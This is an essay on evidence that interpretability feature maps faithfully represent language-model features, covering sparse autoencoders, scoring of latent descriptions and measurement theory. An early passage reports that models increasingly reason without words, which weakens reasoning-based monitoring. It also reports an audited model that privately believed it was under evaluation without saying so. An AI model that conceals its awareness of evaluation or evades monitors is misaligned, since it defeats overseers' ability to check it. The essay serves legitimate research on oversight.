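# What Evidence Shows That an Interpretability Map Faithfully Represents a Model's Features

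## Features, activations and the maps researchers draw of them

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers often run a language model on a large body of text, record the numbers it computes, and assign meanings to parts of what they recorded. For example, they might say that one direction stands for the colour pink, that one cluster holds legal vocabulary, or that the days of the week sit on a circle. Such a description is a feature map. A feature is a property of the input, or a variable, that the model itself represents. A feature map is faithful when the relations it shows hold among the model's internal states and the model uses those states where the map locates them.

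Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) note in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for one popular kind of map, that nobody has true labels for a language model's internal features, so researchers optimise proxy measures instead. This makes faithfulness hard to check, because a map can score well on the proxies without accurately describing the model.

Safety teams increasingly want to rely on such maps. Developers have mostly watched for misbehaviour by reading what a model writes, including its written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team fears this will catch less in future because models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Anthropic found its Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that the written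 reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to develop monitoring that inspects a model's internal numbers directly.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic trained to translate activations into English. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this. The finding is only as reliable as the tool's explanations of the activations.

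### Activations and directions

An activation is the list of numbers, or vector, that a network computes at one layer for one input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total for every token (a word or piece of a word). This running total is the residual stream, and many mapmakers take their readings there. Real activations run to thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the ideas. Suppose that a tiny network, given the words "pink elephant", computes the activation

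$$x = (2,\ 0.6,\ 0.8).$$

An activation made of three numbers is a point in ordinary space, and a direction is an arrow of length one in that space. Suppose the network represents elephants along $e = (1, 0, 0)$ and pinkness along $p = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$. An activation with two units of elephant and one unit of pink is then $2e + p = (2, 0.6, 0.8)$. To recover the amount of pink, a researcher who knows $p$ can multiply the activation by $p$ entry by entry and add up the results (the dot product): $2 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 1$. Pinkness lies in a combination of the second and third numbers, so a researcher who inspected the numbers one at a time would miss it.

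The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that real networks work like this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of the field, gives it two parts. Adding a multiple of a concept's direction to an activation should change the model's behaviour to match the concept, and the dot product of the activation with that direction should roughly measure how strongly the concept is present. The hypothesis has a strong version, in which every concept works this way, and a weak version, in which some do.

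In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added an image model's vector for a picture of an elephant to its vector for a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the model's vector for a picture containing both. Photographs of a real dog and a real cat gave the same result. Over ten further examples, the effect was statistically clear in the network's vectors ($p < 10^{-5}$) and absent in the raw pixels ($p \approx 0.88$). Ten examples are few, though, and two separate objects in one picture are probably the easiest case for addition.

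Barez and colleagues cite the success of probes and steering as evidence for the weak version. Probes are simple models that researchers train to read a property off activations, and steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activation while the model runs. Barez and colleagues also list many counterexamples, including curved features, and treat the hypothesis as a "useful approximation" that holds in some settings.

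According to a second hypothesis, superposition, language models represent far more features than their activations have numbers, by using directions that are almost at right angles. Three numbers leave room for only three directions exactly at right angles to one another. Suppose the third direction in the small network is "ball", $b = (0, 0.8, -0.6)$. If the network also represents whether a text is in French, the new direction must overlap with the old ones. With $f = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, a French text with no elephants, nothing pink and no balls gives a reading of 0.6 for elephant, 0.48 for pink and 0.64 for ball. These false readings can be far smaller in a space of thousands of dimensions, which has room for a vast number of directions almost at right angles. If only a few features are present at a time, the errors seldom add up to much.

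Superposition would explain why single neurons often respond to unrelated things, as the second number in the toy network does when it goes up for pink, balls and French. But other causes could produce the same mixture. Barez and colleagues cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who showed that mixed neurons can arise even when a network has no more features than neurons, and they still regard superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap (2026) question whether neurons often mix unrelated things in the first place. They report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once.

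### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

If features do overlap, researchers need an extra assumption to separate them, as the toy network shows. The French activation $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ equals $1f$, but it also equals exactly $0.6e + 0.48p + 0.64b$. Both "French" and "some elephant, some pink and some ball" therefore fit the activation, and arithmetic alone gives no basis for choosing between them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to favor the description with fewer active parts.

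An SAE is a second network, which researchers train on the recorded activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $z$ that consists mostly of zeros, and its decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original. In the basic version that Karvonen and colleagues describe,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D z + b_D.$$

The $W$'s are tables of learned weights, the $b$'s are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent. Each latent has its own column in $W_D$, a direction that the decoder adds to the reconstruction in proportion to the latent's strength, and the columns together make up the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small:

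$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term, the reconstruction loss, is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of the latents' strengths times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. Both descriptions of the French activation reconstruct it perfectly, so in a dictionary that holds all four directions they differ only in their penalty. The penalty is $\lambda \times 1$ for "French" and $\lambda \times 1.72$ for the mixture, so "French" has the lower total loss.

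Researchers want only a few latents to be active, but the number of active latents has no useful gradient for training, so they penalise the sum of the latents' strengths instead. They also usually fix the decoder columns at length one. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking all its latents and lengthening the columns to compensate, without making anything sparser. A newer design, the top-k SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest latents for each input.

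The loss does not depend on what the latents mean or on what the model goes on to do with the activation. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE that activates one latent at a time. It could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own latent, but researchers would learn nothing about the model from it. A stricter check replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$ while the model runs and measures how well the model still predicts the next token. The score, called "loss recovered", is 1 if the model predicts as well as with the original activation and 0 if it does no better than with the activation set to zero. Karvonen and colleagues treat a good trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as necessary but not sufficient for a good SAE.

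Sparsity can push a dictionary's latents away from the model's features. Suppose a model represents both "pig" and "mammal". A dictionary with a latent for each would have to activate both whenever a pig comes up, since every pig is a mammal. It is sparser to have one latent for pigs and another for all other mammals, because then only one activates. This is called feature absorption, and in practice the exceptions can be arbitrary. A latent that seems to detect words starting with S may respond to 95% of them and miss an arbitrary remainder, because other latents respond to those words instead.

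This is the reason for distinguishing "latent" from "feature". Each latent is a unit of the researcher's tool and may or may not correspond to a feature of the model. Much of the literature uses one word for both. In a footnote to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) state that by "feature" they mean a unit of the SAE, so the millions in their title are latents.

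### How latents get descriptions and scores

A dictionary's latents are of little use until somebody names them, and there are too many to name by hand. Paulo and colleagues built a pipeline that uses language models instead. They run the model under study over ten million tokens of text and record where each latent is active. They then show a second language model forty short passages on which the latent was active, with the relevant tokens marked, and ask it for a description. A scorer model uses the description to predict the latent's behaviour on other passages. The auto-interpretability score measures how well it predicts.

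Researchers score descriptions of latents in several ways. In simulation, the older method, the scorer uses the description to predict how strongly the latent will activate at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In detection, the scorer judges only whether a passage activates the latent at all. In fuzzing, some tokens in a passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether they are the ones that activate the latent. One latent with the description "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" got 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. Another, whose description covers proper and common nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts, got 0.68 and 0.56, which seem appropriate scores for such a vague description. When people rated how well descriptions fitted the passages, their ratings correlated with fuzzing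 at 0.69 and with detection at 0.59.

SAEBench uses a small version of detection. For each latent the judge sees fourteen passages in shuffled order: two where the latent is at its strongest, two drawn with a preference for stronger activity, and ten drawn at random. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) sets out the rule as a formula,

$$\mathrm{Score} = \frac{1}{14} \sum_{m=1}^{14} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m],$$

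where $y_m$ records whether the latent was active in passage $m$, $\hat{y}_m$ is the judge's guess, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. Each passage is 21 tokens long, and a latent counts as active if it rises above 1% of its highest recorded value. Because any one latent is silent on nearly all text, a judge that ignored the description and answered "no" every time would get the ten random passages right and score 71%. A latent at 79% has beaten that by one passage.

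The score measures how well an English sentence fits a latent's pattern of activity. The model under study only supplies the activations, so Paulo and colleagues call such scores correlational. They describe a latent whose effect is easy to state: when it is active, the model tends to produce words related to reputation. But the inputs that activate it follow no simple pattern, and its detection score is only 0.6. A low score therefore does not show that a latent has no effect on the model's output. A plausible description can also be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examines the latents that best predicted the answers in a set of classification tasks, and reports that some had incorrect automatic descriptions and others looked unrelated to the subject of the task they predicted.

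### Three kinds of map

The most common kind of map is a dictionary of latents with descriptions, in which any activation is a sum of a few latents. To be faithful, the dictionary needs more than accurate descriptions. Each latent must be active whenever the model represents the corresponding feature, with no arbitrary 5% of cases missing, and inactive otherwise. The model's later layers must respond to the latent's direction as one would expect from its description. The dictionary must also divide features the way the model does. A latent for "mammals other than pigs" may have a clear description and a high score, but if the model represents mammals in general, the dictionary excludes pigs from a feature that includes them in the model.

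Researchers also plot thousands of activations, or the decoder directions of thousands of latents, in two dimensions to look for clusters and neighbourhoods. This discards most of the information. If someone plotted only the first two numbers of the toy activations, $(2, 0.6, 0.8)$ and $(2, 0.6, -5)$ would land on the same spot. For a plot to be faithful, points that are close together on the page must be close in the full space, and points that are far apart on the page must be far apart there. A cluster of legal terms that appears only on the page is an artefact of the plotting method. The model must also process nearby states similarly for distances in the plot to be meaningful.

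Researchers also claim that some concepts lie on particular shapes, for instance that the model places the days of the week around a circle or numbers along a line. Such a map shows few objects but describes their arrangement in detail. The circle is faithful only if Sunday's state neighbours those of Saturday and Monday in the model's own space, and if the ring is not an artefact of which activations the researcher averaged or which two dimensions they chose. A stricter standard requires that the model compute along the shape, so that pushing an activation part of the way around the circle shifts the model's answers by the corresponding number of days.

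### Four claims inside one map

Researchers who publish a map usually claim that the information is present in the activations, that it has the structure shown, that the model uses it, and that this description is the only one or the best one. It is easy to mistake evidence of one claim for evidence of the others.

Presence is the easiest to establish. If a probe can predict from an activation whether a text is in French, the activation contains that information in some form. In the toy network, a probe could find $f$ even if no later layer used it. Barez and colleagues' definition of a feature therefore requires the geometric structure both to predict the concept and to causally affect the model's behavior.

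Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool has one part that turns an activation into an English description and another that rebuilds the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both parts when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a close match shows only that the description holds enough information to recreate the activation, not that it describes what the activation does, just as a postcode can identify a street without describing its houses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues grant that their training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and they checked their audit findings by independent methods.

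To show that a model uses a component, researchers have to intervene in the model. Ablation removes a component, for example by setting it to zero or to its average value, and steering adds or shifts one. Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour to the extent that performance drops when the researcher ablates it, and sufficient to the extent that performance survives when the researcher replaces everything else with neutral values. Barez and colleagues also say that changing a behaviour by intervention is a much weaker achievement than identifying the mechanism that normally produces it.

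Even a clean causal result does not settle the last claim. Researchers have found a single direction in the residual stream that makes a language model more or less likely to refuse a request. As Barez and colleagues point out, this direction may not be the only representation of refusal in the model, or a complete one, and researchers may have missed other structures that matter just as much. The toy network has the same problem. Steering along $f$ and steering along $0.6e + 0.48p + 0.64b$ are the same operation on the same three numbers, so no experiment that adds this vector can show which description is the model's own. A researcher would have to interfere with $e$, $p$ and $b$ separately and see whether the network gets worse at handling French.

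## Measuring by rule and representing by structure-preserving mapping

Interpretability researchers often assign numbers and positions to parts of a network, such as a score of 0.95 to a latent or a place on a circle to the model's state for Tuesday. The score is correct if whoever computed it followed the agreed procedure, whereas the place on the circle is correct if its relations to the places for the other six days match relations among the model's own states. Most of the theory behind these two kinds of correctness is older than neural networks, and much of it came from a debate over whether psychologists could measure sensations.

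### Assigning numerals by rule

In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether human sensation can be measured. Its nineteen members argued over the sone scale, which assigns numbers to perceived loudness, and never agreed. One member held that a quantitative law of sensation was meaningless until someone explained what it means to add one sensation to another.

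In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) answered the committee. Stevens, who had published the sone scale with a colleague, thought the members were really disagreeing about the word "measurement", which he defined as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules". Any consistent set of rules qualifies, but different rules can produce different kinds of scale. Stevens distinguished four kinds by how far someone could change the numbers without losing anything the scale had recorded.

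| Scale | What an observer must be able to establish | Changes that lose nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | whether two things are the same | exchanging the numbers, one for one | numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | which of two things is greater | any change that keeps the order | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | whether two differences are equal | multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | temperature in Celsius |
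| Ratio | whether two ratios are equal | multiplying by a positive constant | length, weight |

The number of a latent in an SAE's dictionary is nominal. Nothing follows from the fact that latent 4,000 comes after latent 3,999.

Once people have adopted a rule for assigning numbers, they can break it and get a number wrong. Mari (1997), in *The role of determination and assignment in measurement*, imagines a football coach who gives each player a number and later, during a match, reads the numbers off the shirts. The coach can make a mistake when reading the shirts but not when handing out the numbers, because handing them out is just choosing names.

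Units work in the same way. People chose how much matter a kilogram would be, and once they had chosen, a reading could be false. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, explain what a chemist means by reporting that a sample of iron salt weighs 1.679 grams. The sample weighs 1.679 times as much as the gram weight in the chemist's set, and the manufacturer has certified that this weight is 0.0010000 of the standard kilogram, at that time a piece of platinum-iridium kept near Paris. If the gram weight has worn down since then, the report is wrong, however carefully the chemist used the balance. JCGM (2023), in a draft of the international vocabulary of metrology, presents standards and calibration as necessary to guarantee that a result traces back to its reference. NPL India's *Thesaurus* defines adjusting an instrument as making it show "prescribed indications" for given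 values.

All this presupposes that a scale already exists. According to *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement*, which explains the work of a physicist on the British committee, confusing the construction of a scale with its later use leads to "utter confusion". The representational theory of measurement is about construction, and describes what must be true of things such as rods or sounds before numbers can represent them.

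### Three rods laid end to end

The theory goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz in 1887 and Otto Hölder in 1901. Suppes and Zinnes surveyed it in 1963, and David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky developed it in *Foundations of Measurement*, a work in three volumes that began to appear in 1971. It starts from an empirical structure: a set of things, with relations among them that an observer can establish without using numbers. For rods, one relation is "at least as long as", written $\succsim$, which the observer checks by laying two rods side by side. There is also an operation, written $\circ$, of laying rods end to end. The numerical structure consists of the positive real numbers with $\ge$ and $+$. To measure length is to find a function $f$ from rods to numbers such that, for all rods $a$ and $b$,

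$$a \succsim b \iff f(a) \ge f(b), \qquad f(a \circ b) = f(a) + f(b).$$

Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, treat this pair of conditions as the core of every theory of additive measurement. A function that meets them is a homomorphism. An isomorphism would also have to give every rod its own number, which is too strict because two rods can be equally long. The first condition needs a double arrow because, if the arrow ran only from left to right, a function that gave every rod the number 1 would pass, since 1 is at least as great as 1. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, calls the two-way version a strong homomorphism.

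Suppose rod $b$ extends past rod $a$ when the two are laid side by side, and $a$ and $b$ laid end to end exactly match a third rod, $c$. Any acceptable $f$ must therefore give $b$ a larger number than $a$, and give $c$ the sum of their numbers. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 meet both conditions, but so do 2, 3 and 5. These comparisons don't fix the ratio of $b$ to $a$, since $b$'s number is twice $a$'s in the first assignment and one and a half times $a$'s in the second.

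To settle it, the observer lays copies of $a$ end to end, making what Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, call a standard sequence. The centimetre marks on a ruler are an example. If two copies of $a$ exactly match $b$, then $f(b)$ must be $2f(a)$ and $f(c)$ must be $3f(a)$, leaving only $f(a)$ to choose. Choosing 1 gives 1, 2 and 3. Choosing 2.54 gives 2.54, 5.08 and 7.62, which are the same lengths in centimetres instead of inches. Squaring the first set gives 1, 4 and 9, which keeps the order but fails the second condition, because 1 + 4 is not 9. If copies of $a$ never match $b$ exactly, the observer can copy $b$ as well. If ten copies of $b$ are longer than 23 copies of $a$ but shorter than 24, then $b$ is between 2.3 and 2.4 times as long as $a$, and longer rows narrow the range.

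A representation theorem establishes that at least one such $f$ exists if the relations among the things satisfy certain axioms. A uniqueness theorem establishes how any two such functions are related. For length, every other homomorphism $g$ has the form $g(a) = \alpha f(a)$ with $\alpha > 0$, so length is unique up to the choice of unit.

Preference rankings have no operation that corresponds to laying rods end to end, but Rizza gives a procedure for assigning numbers to the ranked items. The first item gets any positive number, say 1. If the subject prefers the second item to the first, it gets $1 + \tfrac12$, and otherwise it gets $\tfrac12$. An item that falls between two others gets their average. If someone likes tea least, juice more and coffee most, the procedure might assign 1 to tea, 1.5 to coffee and 1.25 to juice. These numbers preserve the ranking in both directions, but so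 do 1, 1,000 and 2, because any strictly increasing change keeps the order. The numbers are therefore unique only up to order. Juice is exactly halfway between tea and coffee only because the procedure takes averages, so the spacing gives no information about the drinker.

This limits what people may conclude from such numbers. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On Measurement Scales*, compares two groups of minerals on the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which of them can scratch which. One group has hardnesses of 2, 3 and 4, and the other has three minerals at 3, so both average 3. Replacing every number $x$ with $2^x$ keeps the order but changes the averages to 9.3 and 8. The scale therefore doesn't determine which group is harder on average. Mayo-Wilson (2025), in *Measured Inference*, points out that how strictly statisticians should respect such limits has been controversial for nearly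 eighty years.

### The axioms can be false

The axioms behind a representation theorem are testable claims about the objects being measured. Luce and Suppes list several for additive scales, which can be illustrated with the lengths of rods. The order must be transitive: if rod $a$ is at least as long as rod $b$, and $b$ is at least as long as rod $c$, then $a$ is at least as long as $c$. Laying $a$ before $b$ must give the same length as laying $b$ before $a$ (commutativity). If $a$ is at least as long as $b$, this must still hold after the same rod is added to both (monotonicity). Two copies of a rod laid end to end must be longer than one. Rods reliably satisfy these axioms.

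Loudness failed a comparable test. Rizza describes experiments in which listeners heard two sounds and produced a third that sounded to them like the average of the two. Pfanzagl and colleagues reported in 1973 that the third sound was consistently louder when the first two came in one order than in the other. An ordinary average doesn't depend on order, so a scale that simply gives the third sound the average of the other two numbers cannot represent what those listeners did.

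Other tests went better. In 1996, Louis Narens worked out the conditions that people's numerical estimates of a stimulus's strength must meet to form a proper scale. The central condition was again a kind of commutativity, and experimenters confirmed it in 2000 and 2003. Stevens had relied on such estimates decades earlier, assuming they produced a ratio scale. Narens and Luce object that intuition cannot establish this. The scale type has to be derived from an explicit theory of how people arrive at their estimates, and that theory has to be tested.

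Luce and Suppes class the Archimedean axiom, which requires that enough copies of any rod, however short, will together be longer than any other rod, as not directly testable. Larroulet Philippi repeats a broader doubt that anyone can strictly verify the axioms, because they also cover cases that nobody has observed. Comparisons are also imprecise. Rod $a$ may seem to match $b$, and $b$ may seem to match $c$, while $a$ and $c$ visibly differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes that approximate equality is therefore not transitive. Rizza explains that in some experimental designs, the data can pass the tests of individual axioms even though no assignment of numbers fits the data as a whole. The researcher then has to check directly whether the inequalities have a solution. Researchers therefore build support for a representation gradually, by testing the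 axioms wherever they can and recording how far they hold.

### Disputes about what measurement is

Realists reject the representational theory's account of how numbers relate to things. The psychologist Joel Michell holds that if one rod is twice as long as another, that ratio is already a fact about the rods, and a measurer estimates it without mapping the rods onto a separate world of numbers. *Representational measurement theory* (Michell, 2021) traces the theory to nineteenth-century mathematicians who wanted their subject to be independent of its applications in science, which gave Stevens an opportunity he took half a century later. Realism poses a problem for psychology because an attribute such as depression may have no ratios to estimate. Larroulet Philippi discusses this as the "quantity objection" in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*. If the objection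 is right, better instruments will not help, because the problem lies in what psychologists are trying to measure.

Mari argues that a homomorphism is not enough for measurement, because one person's consistent private judgements can also preserve relations. Mari calls that evaluation. Measurement, for Mari, also requires a well-defined standard outside the person measuring, and a way of comparing things with the standard that does not depend on that person. Mari also denies that people know the relations before they measure. Psychologists assume that "has a higher IQ than" is transitive, but they find out which of two people has the higher IQ only by giving both the test. The relation is transitive because the test's makers score people by something like the number of correct answers, and "greater than" is transitive for numbers.

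In a related criticism, *Two Myths of Representational Measurement* (Tal, 2021) denies that researchers can first extract the structure of a set of objects from data, with no assumptions about quantities, and only then match it to numbers. Tal also denies that only such a match can justify the numbers. Larroulet Philippi criticizes the standard classification of scales. A mineralogist might know that no step on a hardness scale is three or more times as large as any other. This is more information than an ordinal scale conveys and less than an interval scale does, and the standard classification has no category for it. Larroulet Philippi would rather define scales by what researchers believe about the intervals.

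Heilmann (2014), in *A New Interpretation of the Representational Theory of Measurement*, avoids most of these objections by claiming less for the theory. Heilmann treats it as a library of theorems about when numbers can represent qualitative relations of any sort, including relations between imaginary or idealised objects. One use of these theorems is backwards engineering, Heilmann's term for starting with numbers that people already use without a clear foundation, as economists do when they discount the future, and working out what relations would have to hold for those numbers to be meaningful.

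Rizza replies that Heilmann, Larroulet Philippi and Tal have all mistaken the simplest part of measurement theory for the whole. Measurement theorists codify empirical content, which means they put it into a form from which somebody can recover it, and a homomorphism is only one way to do that. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the positions of three islands. The sender divides the chart into 35 squares, in five rows of seven, and sends a string of 35 digits, with a 1 for each square containing an island and a 0 for each of the rest. The receiver splits 35 into its prime factors, 5 and 7, redraws the grid and finds the islands without needing a structure-preserving map.

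The codes need not be numbers either. Rizza cites a proposal by Reinhard Niederée to record an object's length as the set of comparisons that hold between copies of it and copies of a unit, much like the comparison of ten copies of $b$ with 23 and 24 copies of $a$. Some models run in the opposite direction from the one Tal criticises, starting with the numbers that listeners gave to sounds and working back to relations among the sounds. But Rizza concedes to Tal that representation theorems poorly describe how physicists measure things.

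This answers the objection that measurement theory depends entirely on homomorphisms. But the island example also shows how a feature map could mislead. Although the string records where every island is, its adjacent seventh and eighth digits stand for squares at opposite edges of the chart, so anyone who read the string as a picture would get the geography wrong.

### What a feature map has to preserve

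People read feature maps as pictures. They assume that nearby points are similar and that latents with separate descriptions are separate things in the model. A map that only codifies the activations, in Rizza's sense, can be complete and still mislead these readers. The English descriptions that Anthropic's tool uses to rebuild an activation are a code of this kind.

An auto-interpretability score is a measurement by rule. SAEBench specifies how to choose the passages and when a latent counts as active, and a researcher who departs from these rules gets the wrong score. The judge model is also part of the standard, because a different judge might make different guesses.

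The score can be correct even when the map is wrong. Suppose a dictionary for the small network of three numbers has latents for elephant, pink and ball, with decoder directions $e$, $p$ and $b$. If we exchange the directions of the elephant and pink latents and change nothing else, each latent is still active on the same passages, because that depends only on the encoder, so all the descriptions and scores stay the same. But the map now places pink along $e$, and a researcher who steers with "pink" steers toward elephant instead. The scores therefore cannot be evidence for the map's claims about directions.

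Reconstruction loss would reveal this exchange but not the split between pigs and all other mammals, which means a pig and a cow share no latent.

Heilmann's backwards engineering can be applied to the auto-interpretability score. The score needs no defence as a count of correct guesses, but treating it as a degree of interpretability requires an independent way to establish that one latent is more interpretable than another. The human ratings that Paulo and colleagues collected are a start, but they agreed only moderately with the detection scores. Comparing averages also requires equal intervals, meaning that equal differences in score represent equal differences in interpretability. For example, if the latents in one dictionary score 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and those in another all score 0.8, the two averages are equal. If the scores are squared, the first dictionary has the higher average,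 0.67 to 0.64. If their square roots are taken instead, the second does, 0.894 to 0.890. Both transformations preserve the order of the scores, so if the scores carry only an order, we can't tell which dictionary is more interpretable on average.

A feature map is a representation in the sense used for the rods only if it has an empirical structure to preserve. That structure consists of the model's states and the relations among them, which a researcher must be able to establish without consulting the map.

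Co-activation is the easiest relation to record. If a model represents both "pig" and "mammal", the pig latent in a faithful dictionary is active only when the mammal latent is. But a researcher who measures co-activation from the latents has the same problem as Mari's psychologist. The sparsity penalty discourages latents from being active together, so part of the pattern comes from the dictionary's design. Evidence that the model represents both "pig" and "mammal" has to come from probes or interventions.

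Substitution is more demanding. Two states are substitutable if a researcher can put one in place of the other while the model runs and its predictions stay the same, within some tolerance. A plot represents this relation by nearness. Substitutable states must be near each other, and nearby states must be substitutable, since a plot with every point on the same spot would meet the first condition trivially. Because of the tolerance, substitution may not be transitive, which is also the trouble with approximate equality. On a ring of weekday states, each state might be substitutable for the next even though Monday is not substitutable for Thursday. Nearness on a plot need not be transitive either, but cluster membership is, because two points that each share a cluster with a third must share it with each other. If substitution among the model's states is not transitive, a plot with sharp clusters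 misrepresents it.

Researchers can also order directions by their effect on the output. For example, steering along $u$ may raise the probability of French words more than steering along $v$ does. Adding two steering vectors then resembles laying two rods end to end. Monotonicity tests the model, but commutativity does not, because vectors have the same sum in either order. Monotonicity means that if $u$ has more effect than $v$, then $u + w$ should have more effect than $v + w$ for any third vector $w$. If that fails, no assignment of one number to each direction can represent the effects as sums.

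Klindt and colleagues ran a test of this sort when they added the vectors for an elephant and a pink ball, but they tested the step from pictures to activations. Making a feature map adds a second step, from activations to a dictionary, a plot or a curve, and this step can lose structure that the first preserved.

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a theory of measurement for AI systems in general that combines representational theory with metrology, psychometrics and measure theory, the mathematics that underlies probability. Perrier describes current AI evaluation as "a sort of wild-west" of practices that nobody can compare. The proposal divides an AI system into five layers, from the hardware up to its social setting, because different layers call for different methods. Ordinary instruments can measure electricity use on a ratio scale,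 while a place on a leaderboard is ordinal. Researchers can read a network's weights directly, but working out what the weights mean for its behaviour takes further inference, which Perrier counts among the challenges of interpretability. Perrier also doubts that systems can be ranked in a single order of capability, since one system may be better than another at some tasks and worse at others.

The proposal is an outline without experiments, and its examples mostly compare whole systems, but one suggestion also applies to feature maps. Perrier suggests that anyone making a measurement claim declare the empirical system, the numerical system, the function that maps the first to the second, and the transformations that leave the claim intact. For a plot of a model's states, the empirical system could be the states, related by whether one can be substituted for another. The numerical system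 would be points in the plane, related by nearness, and the function would be the plotting method. Rotating, reflecting or enlarging the whole plot would leave the claim intact, provided that the threshold for nearness grew with the plot. Another researcher could then test the plot by substituting states and checking whether the nearby ones, and only those, were interchangeable.

The researcher has to choose the relations before looking for a map that fits. Suppes and Zinnes warn that if the relations can be as contrived as people like, any finite set of things has the same structure as some numerical system. The mathematician Max Newman had raised a similar difficulty against Bertrand Russell in 1928.

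## Proofs that a matching structure can almost always be found

Russell held that people never perceive physical things directly and know only the structure of the physical world, meaning that its parts stand in some relation with the same pattern as people's perceptions. Newman objected that this is almost no knowledge at all. Any collection with enough things in it has some relation with the right pattern, so knowing only that one exists gives us no information about the world beyond the number of things in it. The same objection could apply to a finding that a model's internal states share the structure of the week or the colour wheel.

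### Seven points and the days of the week

Suppose a researcher gives a language model seven unrelated words, records one activation for each, and labels the activations with the days of the week in no particular order.

| Word | eel | anvil | glove | drum | bishop | fork | candle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday | Saturday | Sunday |

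We can now define a relation $R$ that holds from eel to anvil, from anvil to glove and so on along the row, and from candle back to eel. $R$ holds from one activation to another exactly when the second one's day comes right after the first one's, so the labels preserve the order of the week in both directions, as a strong homomorphism must. The researcher never looked at the activations and didn't need to, because in mathematics any set of pairs of the seven points is a relation. The other 5,039 ways of assigning the labels work equally well, because some relation fits each of them.

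In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière raise Newman's objection when discussing whether a language model's states can represent the world by sharing its structure. In *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023), Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues explain how the objection applies to word vectors. If we link each word in a model's vocabulary to the words with the nearest vectors, some relation among the things we want the words to represent will have exactly the same pattern of links, whatever the model is like.

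This argument works only while the relation is unspecified, because the match can fail once a researcher names the relation in advance. Li and colleagues compared distances between a model's word vectors with distances between brain scans of people reading the same words. They fitted a simple mapping from scans to vectors on some of the words and tested it on others. In the best cases, the right word was among the ten nearest about 25% of the time. Random guessing among the 1,291 words in one of their datasets would succeed 0.77% of the time, and the success rate with vectors from fastText, an older and simpler method, was 6.43%. Newman's objection cannot explain that gap, but the result does not show whether the model uses those distances.

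The relation also has to be named before any search begins. Suppose a researcher records activations for the real names of the days, projects them onto a plane, and checks whether their order around the centre matches the order of the week. Seven points can be ordered around a ring in 360 ways if direction doesn't matter, so a random order has a 1 in 360 chance of matching. A researcher who tries 1,000 planes with random orders should expect two or three matches.

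### Matching a network to an algorithm

Many interpretability researchers ask for more than a matching pattern. They propose an algorithm that the network might be running and check whether the two respond in the same way to interventions. Causal abstraction is the theory of when they do. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition as

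$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

$L$ is the network and $H$ is the algorithm. $L_i$ is the network after an intervention $i$, and $\mathrm{Run}$ gives the resulting values of all the variables. The function $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and $\omega$ translates interventions. If we intervene on the network and translate the resulting values, we must get the same values as if we had translated the intervention and run the algorithm under it. This resembles the condition for rods, with interventions in place of laying rods end to end.

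The usual way to build $\tau$ is to divide the network's variables into groups. In the definition from *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), each variable of the algorithm gets its own group and a function from the group's values to the variable's values. An optional last group holds the network variables that the algorithm doesn't use.

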